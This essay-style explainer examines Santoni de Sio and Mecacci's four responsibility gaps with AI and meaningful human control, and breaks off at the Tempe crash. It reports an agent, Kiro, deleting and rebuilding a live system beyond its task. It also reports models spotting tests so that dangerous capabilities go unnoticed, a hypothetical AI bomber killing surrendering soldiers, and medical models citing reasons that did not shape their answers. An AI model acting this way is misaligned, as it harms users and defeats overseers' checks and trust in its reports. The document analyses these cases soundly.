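# Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence

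## Matthias's argument of 2004 and the reply from ordinary accidents

A responsibility gap arises when it seems that someone should bear responsibility for an outcome, but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers use the term mostly for harm that involves artificial intelligence (AI). In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the gap is a set of at least four problems, which concern blame, the duty of individuals to explain themselves, the duty of public bodies to do so, and the duty to prevent harm. These problems have different technical, organisational and legal causes, and machines that do not learn can also produce them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four by designing technology, and the institutions around it, for "meaningful human control".

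"Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021) replies to an older and simpler argument by Andreas Matthias. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced that term for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His argument concerns what the 2021 paper calls culpability, which is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. Matthias himself mostly treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability to pay for damage, as one thing.

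### The argument from learning machines

Matthias's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over her behaviour and its consequences.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. It specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict it. She answers for the results as long as the machine works as specified, and the maker answers if it does not.
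3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts. Its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
5. There will therefore be a growing class of harms for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

The manual in premise 2 can be common knowledge rather than a document. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a person who burns down his house with one is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because users don't expect candles to explode.

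Matthias illustrates the premises with an elevator. An office tower installs elevators whose software learns the building's traffic by trial and error to shorten waiting times. One day an elevator leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer replies that the software had altered its own parameters since delivery, so he could neither predict nor prevent this wait. He may even be able to prove that the software will eventually reach the best overall waiting time, but that would not rule out mistakes along the way, because learning by trial and error requires them.

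Matthias describes two versions of the Mars vehicle. In the first, a technician steers it by radio from Earth. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible, and that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It also falls into a hole. The technician did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using experience it had gathered on Mars.

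Matthias places these cases in a history of programming in which the programmer goes from being a "coder" to a "creator of software organisms" and gradually loses control. The coder writes every statement of the program, can inspect all of it, and is therefore responsible for every error. With expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer determines the order in which the program runs, but she can still read and correct the rules. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so she can only test it. With reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used by the elevator, the system keeps learning while in use, so even her test results go out of date. Genetic programming simulates the evolution of candidate programs and produces a program that no person wrote. Agents that move about, in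 software or in the physical world, also act out of her sight.

Over this history, people lose the ability to understand how the machine works. Separately, the machine begins to change after they have tested it. Matthias relies mainly on the second development.

### Accident or gap?

Matthias defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody has enough control to bear responsibility for the outcome. Nobody had enough control over the steered Mars vehicle to bear responsibility for its loss, yet he treats the case as an ordinary accident that society knows how to absorb. If lack of control is enough for a gap, the steered vehicle has one too, and if taxes and insurance are enough to deal with it, they might also be enough for the learning vehicle.

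His text suggests two ways to separate the cases. The first is by cause: a decision by its own software made the learning vehicle fall, whereas a storm and a slow radio link caused the other loss. But this does not explain why someone must be to blame for a software decision but not for a storm. The second way, by regularity, works better. Sandstorms interrupt normal operation, whereas mistakes are part of normal operation for a machine that learns by trial and error, and Matthias expects such machines to spread through medicine, traffic control and power stations. A society can more easily absorb an occasional loss without a culprit than a steady stream of them. This difference is real but one of degree, so the gap becomes a question of how much harm without a culprit people should tolerate.

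The makers of a learning machine also differ in that they give up control on purpose, which counts against Matthias because we can ask them to answer for that choice. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. It is different, since blame for a sale is not blame for one particular half-hour on the 34th floor. But blame for the sale may still satisfy someone who wants to know who should answer for the executive's loss. Similarly, we blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child without asking whether he could have known which child he would hit.

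Suppose the manufacturer does advertise the dangers. The buyer then knows that the elevators will strand some passengers, but not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge. He says that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against error, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. His dismissal seems too quick. The figure is useless to someone who must foresee the individual failure, but premise 1 leaves open whether a person must foresee that much to be fairly held responsible.

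Matthias's argument is strongest when the risk is known, small and worth taking, because then nobody seems to have done wrong. But he gives half of his critics' reply himself when he discusses one such case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He writes that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

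### Do the AI agents of 2026 learn in use?

Premise 3 does not fit most current AI agents in the way Matthias imagined. An agent here is a large language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agent design, most agents run on frozen models, whose weights stay fixed during use because continual updates are costly and complex.

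Their behaviour can still change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory systems for agents, gave frozen models an external store in *Learning on the Job*, where the models wrote short rules after each simulated conversation with a bank customer. When Claude Sonnet 5 also received corrections after its failures, its success rate rose from about 25% to 40%, though its weights did not change. Rules in plain language raise Matthias's worry less than weights do, because a person can read and correct them as she could the rules of an old expert system. It is harder to foresee how a model will use its stored experience. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found that a small model with records of its earlier attempts solved 49% of tasks, up from 29%, but often skipped inspecting and checking the task in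 hand, a habit nobody had programmed. They also cite recent systems that do update their weights during deployment, so premise 3 is literally true of some agents.

An agent that learns nothing in use can also be unpredictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Over two years, capability had improved rapidly but reliability only slightly. Meanwhile, testing, the one check that Matthias leaves to the maker of a trained network, has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models more often distinguish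 a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The premise therefore needs amending, because learning during use is only one of several sources of unpredictability. Later writers have in effect amended it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies Matthias's term to language models that keep no memory between conversations, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the gap simply to the fact that users, developers and deployers have incomplete control over an agent.

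The footnote about the elevator's seller also applies to the amended argument. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service for tracking cloud costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no means of interrupting the agent. But they also trace such events to the people who define an agent's permissions and authorise its use, and they note that Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to agents. On their account, several people have choices to defend even if nobody foresaw the deletion.

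### Killer robots and collapsing bridges

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He then considers who should stand trial. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and once the weapon learns and chooses for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander resembles an officer who fires artillery and accepts that shells may stray, except that this weapon selects its own targets. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and a machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be another soldier whose life the army ought to protect. Sparrow compares such weapons to child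 soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. He also draws a distinction missing from the Mars cases, between weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find anyone responsible and weapons that are merely involved in an accident without a culprit. He objects only to the first kind, since such accidents happen in every war.

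Simpson and Müller (2015; in print 2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, begin their answer by using Matthias's comparison against him. They argue that an agent's half-formed competence does not excuse the people who deploy that agent. Whoever arms children and sends them to fight is responsible for the killings that follow, and it is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let him drive alone.

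Simpson and Müller then grant that a different gap, in blame, remains, but argue that it can be acceptable. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be. A bridge, for example, might have to withstand temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it fails within those conditions, the engineer, the regulator or a user is responsible. If it collapses under rainfall expected once in 300 years, possibly nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Someone may still owe compensation without deserving blame, as a drug company may for a rare side effect. Simpson and Müller mention automated elevators as machines that can leave this kind of gap. On their view, if the elevator met a proper standard, Matthias's executive would have nobody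 to blame and would not need to blame anybody.

Simpson and Müller require risk to be fairly distributed as well as low in total. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. They would accept a policy that removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million, provided no equally effective policy spreads the benefit more evenly. Robot weapons could have a similar effect, removing the danger to the soldiers they replace and reducing it for enemy civilians. On their view, the weapons must therefore pose less risk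 to those civilians than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

### The rejoinder of 2021

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the two camps "fatalism" and "deflationism". Fatalists, among whom they count Matthias and Sparrow, hold that the gap is new and intractable. Deflationists hold that it is neither new nor a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the literature by these labels, but they are a little rough. Matthias thought that traditional concepts could not bridge the gap, but he ended by calling for a way to address it in moral practice and legislation. Simpson and Müller admit a gap in blame and deny only that it must be a moral failing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise this, and distinguish the pair from cruder deflationists who would accept any loss of responsibility in return for fewer deaths.

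The paper also agrees with them that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable. But it objects that the comparison with bridges comes close to assuming what is in dispute. The comparison excuses people who have taken reasonable care, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom the paper cites, points out that the law's usual assumptions about foresight may not hold for systems with emergent behaviour. Manufacturers, programmers and users also all shape the product, so no one party has exclusive control over it. Even the test of fairness is hard to apply, because the designers and users of an opaque system may be unable to tell that it discriminates.

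This is a good objection to the view that the matter is closed. Limits on load and temperature describe a bridge's working conditions well, but it is hard to write a comparable list for an agent that may fail when a user rewords a request. Still, this seems hard because of what we don't yet know, rather than impossible in principle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, which would be a crude tolerance level.

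Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry about who would set the standard. "As low as technologically feasible" sounds like a question for engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect of them when a well-informed public would disagree. Courts that hear medical negligence cases have moved away from relying on professional opinion alone, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests. The paper is unfair to Simpson and Müller here, because they describe the tolerance level as a normative concept that includes moral considerations, and they give governments the duty to set that level, test the machines and license them. They also hold that an authority that fails, without excuse, to regulate is itself to blame for killings within the tolerance level.

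A narrower worry remains, because regulators will depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible, and a standard tied to what is feasible now gives engineers little reason to improve on it. Even if regulators got the standard right, that would settle only who deserves blame. A doctor might still be unable to explain to a patient a diagnosis that an AI system helped her reach, and the system's designers might still think that preventing harm was somebody else's job.

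## The four gaps set out in 2021

A doctor can be free of blame for a missed tumour and still owe her patient an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci account for cases like this by separating several meanings of "responsibility". They start from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished four in the 1960s. Role-responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to keep her ship safe. Causal responsibility means only having caused something, so a storm can be responsible for a flood. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what rules require and follow them, which a small child lacks. Liability-responsibility is being open to blame, punishment or a claim for damages.

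Santoni de Sio and Mecacci revise this list, drawing on later writers, mainly John Gardner, Mark Bovens and Ibo van de Poel. Roughly, liability becomes culpability, capacity becomes moral accountability and role becomes active responsibility. They take public accountability from Bovens. They drop causal responsibility because it also applies to things like storms, which nobody expects to answer for what they cause.

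Gardner's contribution matters most for the argument with Simpson and Müller. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) describes "basic responsibility" as the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. He thinks Hart made too much of blame and punishment. He argues that even if a society abolished trials, penalties and reproaches, it would still be fitting for people to give reasons for what they did. If he is right, showing that nobody deserves blame for an accident does not settle whether anyone can explain it.

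### Culpability

People blame a wrongdoer who has neither a justification nor an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate how AI multiplies excuses with the example of a car that has an automated driving system. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third provides software that learns from data, some of it collected from other drivers. A person sits at the wheel. Public agencies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The car has an avoidable crash that none of these people could individually have predicted or prevented. Some of them may have acted wrongly, but each has a legitimate excuse.

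This crash was avoidable, unlike the collapse of Simpson and Müller's bridge, whose engineers had a justification for building it no stronger. Suppose the sensor's supplier knows that low sun interferes with it, the carmaker knows that many buyers drive home at sunset, and the driver knows only that the dealer called the car safe. Together they know enough to prevent the crash. If it was somebody's job to put these facts together, that person may be to blame and there is no gap. Otherwise, the problem began earlier, when people divided up the duty to prevent harm without assigning this part of it to anyone.

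Organisations produced such situations long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find an individual who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes how this happens in government. Many people handle a policy before it takes effect. New committee members follow traditions whose origin they don't know, add ideas of their own, and often leave before anyone can see how those ideas turned out.

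Bovens lists four ways to respond. A court can hold the organisation itself to account, which spares it from working out who did what. The person at the top can take the blame for everyone. In principle, a court could also pick any member and make him answer for the whole. Or it can judge each person by his own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with doctors. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest, because blaming the leader or any one member for everything can punish people out of proportion to what they did. AI makes this approach the hardest of the four to apply, since a court must reconstruct how each contribution affected the result, and some contributions now affect it through software that nobody can fully explain. A court can still hold the organisation to account, although some philosophers doubt that an organisation, which has no mind of its own, can deserve blame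 in the way a person can.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore say that the culpability gap existed before AI, but that AI creates new versions of it and makes it more visible. They worry that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to make a system safe, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. They also worry that people who have been wronged find no proper target for their anger, and may either despair of justice or look for a scapegoat.

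These reasons vary in strength. Compensation does not depend on blame, as Simpson and Müller's example of the drug company illustrates. The point about incentives is a plausible prediction about behaviour, but the 2021 paper offers no data for it. Scapegoating is a more specific danger in a long chain of people, because the driver is the easiest to find.

### Moral accountability

Moral accountability is the duty to answer at least some of the "why" questions that friends and colleagues often ask each other without meaning to accuse anyone, such as why someone was late or turned down a job. Unlike culpability, it is something a person should want to have, because answering is part of understanding one's own conduct and of living with others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that exchanging reasons builds trust, and that people who expect questions take more care.

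In their main example, a doctor uses a deep-learning system to diagnose a patient. Developers trained the system on cases with known answers, but neither they nor the doctor can say exactly how it tells a positive case from a negative one, so she can't explain the reasons for the diagnosis to her patient. This opacity is only one cause of the gap. A long chain of decisions can also leave each person unsure what part they played. Companies hide how their products work, even when their own engineers understand it, to protect the products from competitors and keep customers dependent on them. The gap can also open inside a company if its engineers have no opportunity to discuss their product's purpose with one another.

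The doctor can account for her own conduct but not for the medical judgement on which she acted, so the gap is narrower than the example first suggests. She can tell the patient that the system did better than specialists in trials, that it gave a clear result, and that she saw no reason to overrule it. For Gardner, this would show that she is a responsible agent, since he requires only an intelligible account, which need not be a good one. But her account explains why she trusts the machine, while the patient wants to know what about his body points to this disease. Doctors also rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not describe, but somebody in the laboratory can describe it, whereas even the system's designers cannot fully explain its result.

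The evidence for opacity in the 2021 paper dates from 2016, when a diagnostic network typically gave a result without reasons. Language models now give reasons whenever a doctor asks. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined whether the medical concepts that such models cite influence their answers. Symptoms did so in only 19.2% of 156 instances, and anatomical concepts, which did best, in 31.8% of 170. In one case a model cited heart anomalies and two diagnoses that affected its answer, but also the mother's substance use, which had no effect. Models could be accurate and consistent and still cite concepts that did not influence their answers. That is a problem for hospitals choosing a system because, as *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) points out, most medical benchmarks mainly measure accuracy.

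*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence that language models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. Both findings can be true, since a list of reasons may be informative overall even if most of them played no part in a particular answer. A developer can use such a list to anticipate a model's behaviour, but a patient who asks about one diagnosis needs to know which reasons contributed to it. The doctor of 2026 can therefore tell the patient more than the doctor of 2021 could, but she may pass on a false explanation in good faith, and neither of them would notice.

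### Public accountability

Politicians, civil servants and public agencies owe more formal explanations. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, as with an ombudsman, who often has no power to punish but can still get results. A ministry that put the code of its benefits software online would be more transparent, but this would not be enough to make it accountable on Bovens's definition, because nobody in particular would have to read the code or respond.

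In many agencies, different people now make the decisions that need explaining. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces this change in the Netherlands. Officials used to meet applicants, weigh their circumstances and decide. Later they mostly typed information into a computer and checked the result. Now the computer decides most cases alone, and the discretion lies with the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who work with the data. In 2014, the agency that pays Dutch child benefit left 77% of decisions to the computer. The tax authority did so for about 90% of 11 million annual returns. Agencies also use each other's decisions as inputs. A municipality registers a birth, the benefit agency uses that record to prepare the parents' claim, and another agency uses the outcome to start on a means-tested supplement. A parent who finds a mistake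 in the supplement may not know which of the three to ask.

Accountability was weak in the older system. Dutch officials once gave female students smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and through the 1980s the country had no independent judge for disputes with the administration. Today a judge can review a decision on appeal, but an appeal concerns one person's case, whereas a programmer's reading of the law affects everyone whose case the software handles. Even if the right forum exists, it may not hear from the people who made the important choice.

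Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega, say that three kinds of "black box" can hide such choices. In a technical black box, people cannot follow how the algorithm reaches its result. An organisational one arises when programmers and analysts work out of public sight, or when data pass through so many agencies that nobody can trace an error. A legal one arises when a private supplier is not legally required to disclose information. Making an algorithm easier to understand addresses only the technical kind.

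Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their example of private suppliers from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in American welfare systems. The best known of these systems was Indiana's. In November 2006, as Eubanks recounts in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, the state's governor announced a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM and Affiliated Computer Services to modernise and privatise the process that decided who could receive food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Applicants now applied online, faxed their documents to a processing centre and waited for a telephone interview. Caseworkers took the next task from a computerised queue instead of looking after particular families, so no one worker saw an applicant's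 whole case.

The centre lost so many documents that advocates called it a black hole. If a page was too dark to read, or an applicant missed a call, the system's rules led to a denial for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". According to the book, the letters gave no further explanation, and people sometimes spent weeks finding out that a single signature was missing. Eubanks (2013), in *caseworkers vs computers*, describes an eighty-year-old woman who lost her Medicaid because she did not ring a hotline while she was in hospital with heart failure. By 2009, more than a million Indiana residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, and denials were 54% higher than in the previous three years. Automation does not account for the whole rise, because a recession and floods had also greatly increased applications.

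Indiana's system consisted of web forms, fax machines, a task queue and strict rules. It supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that systems that don't learn can also cause gaps, and it shows that the obstacle need not be a secret algorithm. An applicant could demand a hearing, but Eubanks notes that the state had to conduct and pay for it, although a private company's employees had handled the case. The body that answered to the forum therefore had not dealt with the applicant.

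Accountability did work at higher levels, though slowly. In May 2008, 500 people attended a public meeting in Muncie where benefit recipients testified. The governor cancelled the contract after three years and called the plan a flawed concept. When the state and IBM went to court over the contract, the trial judge wrote that "both parties are to blame". The public eventually got an admission of failure, but for three years individual applicants could not find out why they had lost their benefits.

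### Active responsibility

Culpability and the two kinds of accountability concern things that have already happened. Bovens calls such responsibility passive and contrasts it with active responsibility, which concerns the future. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define active responsibility as the duty to promote certain goals and values that a society shares. For the people who design, manage or use AI, this includes making sure that their systems do not harm others and, ideally, do some good.

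Using a distinction from van de Poel and Martin Sand, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways people can fall short of an obligation. First, they may not see it. A manager at an IT company, for example, sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that she is not obliged to prevent any damage to users' privacy, well-being or political freedom. Her education and the business culture around her have taught her to think so. Second, people may see the obligation but lack the ability or motivation to meet it. A soldier with a new AI weapon knows that he must obey international law, but uses the weapon illegally because he has had too little technical training or cannot resist pressure from his superiors. Van de Poel and Sand would call the manager's failing a gap in obligation and the soldier's a gap in virtue.

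Real people can fall between these two descriptions. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) studied the analysts who build and run algorithmic systems for the Dutch police. The analysts had real discretion and knew which public values were at stake, but they often did not act on that knowledge. They argued in various ways that the responsibility was not theirs, or not very great. They knew more than the manager does, but like her they assigned the duty to others. Better ethics lessons would probably do little for people who already know which values matter, but a clear statement of who must protect those values might do more.

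Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet addressed this gap "as such", although they draw on earlier work about engineers' duties. The philosopher Udo Pesch had argued in 2015 that engineers work between science, the market and the state, and so lack a settled idea of whether they should aim at truth, innovation or sales. He thought this was because thinkers had reflected for centuries on the purposes of states, markets and science, but much less on the purpose of technology. Writers on responsibility gaps, meanwhile, started with an accident and looked for someone to blame. When they discussed the networks in which engineers work, they mostly asked how a network lets people escape blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the same network can keep people from recognising their duties beforehand.

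The word "gap" fits this case less obviously than the other three, where blame or an explanation is owed but cannot be given. Here the duty may be clear to an outsider, and somebody fails to carry it out. If the soldier knew the law and could have refused the order, he is to blame for the illegal use, and there is no gap in culpability. The distinction is still useful for preventing harm, because a trial afterwards will not give the next soldier better training.

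### One hospital, four repairs

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe "at least four" interconnected gaps, but an invented case can show how much they differ. A public hospital buys software that sorts chest scans into "urgent" and "routine". The software does not learn or change after the company delivers it. It marks one woman's scan as routine, a busy doctor agrees, and eight months later a colleague finds a tumour.

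The hospital first makes sure that somebody can fairly be blamed next time. It trains its head of radiology in the software's limits and gives her the power to refuse it. If she now approves the software for scans she knows it handles badly, she is culpable. But the doctor who meets the patient still cannot explain why the software classified a particular scan as routine.

So the hospital buys a version that reliably identifies what influenced each result. The doctor can now tell a patient that the software misclassified a shadow as an old scar, and why she agreed. But she cannot tell him why the cutoff between urgent and routine is set where it is. The company's analysts set it there to keep the urgent list short, and a confidentiality clause prevents the health authority from asking about it.

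The hospital renegotiates the contract. Each year, its managers and the company's analysts must defend that line before a public health board, which can order changes or end the contract. The board questions them closely about the figures they bring. Nobody brings figures on an older scanner in the east wing, whose images the software often misreads. The company's engineers have noticed the problem but think the hospital should choose suitable equipment, while the hospital's technicians think the company should test its own product.

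Finally, both sides agree who must look for such failures and set aside staff and time to do it. They find the scanner problem and correct it. A year later the software and the doctor both miss a tumour so unusual that no reasonable test would have included it. She can explain to the patient what happened, the board can question the hospital and the company, and the engineers start work on the fault. Nobody deserves blame for the missed tumour, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that this will be true of some harms.

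## Meaningful human control as the proposed remedy

The invented hospital needed four remedies because closing one gap left the others open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of the literature offers only one remedy at a time. They warn that this encourages "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's word for the belief that a new technique can solve a complicated social or political problem by itself. They discuss two such remedies, explainable AI and new liability rules.

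### Explanations and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a system explainable if its users can study and understand how it turns inputs into outputs. They argue that explainability is not enough to close the gaps. Given plenty of time, a few experts may be able to explain afterwards a failure that nobody could have predicted and nobody had both the duty and the means to prevent.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that some gaps can close without meaningful human control. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be to blame for the civilians it unlawfully kills, even if nobody can explain why it targeted them. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Like Matthias's footnote about the elevator's seller, this argument places the blame on an earlier decision. It works less well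 for accountability because, like the doctor with her diagnosis, the manager could explain her own decision but not the machine's.

Legal reformers have concentrated on victims who cannot prove that anyone was at fault. Some propose compensating them without such proof, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested a form of legal personhood for robots. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that such rules determine who pays but not who is responsible. Courts also need proof of serious harm, so they miss risky work that happens to hurt nobody, and a rich company can treat damages as a business cost.

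The European Union has since put most of its effort into compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer is not automatically excused because the software changed itself. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss. Under such a rule, Matthias's executive could not claim for his missed meeting, and Indiana's applicants could not claim for their lost benefits.

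A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement, which leaves such claims mostly to national law.

The Product Liability Directive therefore helps compensate victims whom the culpability gap would otherwise leave without redress, but it does not identify anyone who deserves blame. Disclosure in court may give a victim part of the explanation that moral accountability requires, but the directive does almost nothing for public accountability. The prospect of paying damages supports active responsibility by giving manufacturers a reason to prevent harm, though a company can act on that incentive without recognising any duty.

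### Where the idea of control comes from

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed that human control had to be "meaningful", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They point out that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee control. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision but has no information to judge it by.

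Santoni de Sio and Mecacci start from "guidance control", a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. Under this theory, the process that leads to a person's action must be able to recognise strong reasons and respond to them in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go out and help someone, but cannot make himself do it, lacks this ability. The process must also be the person's own, which means that she accepts that others may fairly react to the actions it produces. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot excuse the result by saying that the coin decided it.

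Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for choices that have ordinary causes. This suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. If responsibility required a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might immediately end that responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

The first part of guidance control becomes "tracking". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if her belief would have followed the facts had they been different. Suppose a weapon has a system for detecting children near a target. It tracks their presence if two statements hold:

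- If there were no children near the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children near the target, the system would report them.

A good record is not enough to establish these statements. A well-known image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The researchers had trained it badly on purpose to test whether explanations would help people notice the flaw, and the explanations did help. Explainable AI can therefore help people check tracking, even if it cannot close the gaps alone.

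The system must also respond to the reasons people have for acting on the facts. If the presence of children is a reason to call off an attack, the attack must stop. This condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, meaning the technology and the people, organisations and rules around it, so the machine need not work this out itself. Engineers can also change the surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy the condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

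Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the second part of guidance control into a condition called "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. With a complex machine, someone else may have made the earlier choice. The tracing condition therefore requires that at least one person involved in design or use can understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

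The same person must meet both requirements. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that using it properly is the commanders' job. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. The army would then have the necessary knowledge and a sense of responsibility, but there would still be a gap because no one person had both.

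Santoni de Sio and Mecacci match tracking and tracing to the four gaps roughly as follows:

| Gap | What tracking contributes | What tracing contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Draws attention to everyone whose aims shaped the system, including companies and regulators | Prevents both scapegoating and impunity for avoidable accidents |
| Moral accountability | Identifies more people who owe an explanation | Ensures that users, such as doctors, understand the system and their part in the decision |
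| Public accountability | Identifies more organisations that owe the public an explanation | Keeps public officials, and not only contractors, able and willing to explain |
| Active responsibility | Helps designers, managers and policymakers notice conflicts of values and their own duties | Gives people the knowledge, skill, opportunity and motivation to carry out their duties |

The tracing column requires more than the 2018 definition does. One engineer who understands the hospital's scan software and accepts responsibility for it would satisfy that definition, even if the doctor could not explain a result to her patient. To close the accountability gaps, the person who owes the explanation must understand the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise this when they discuss doctors and civil servants, but it makes tracing a series of conditions rather than a single one, with a condition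 for each relationship in which one person must answer to another.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

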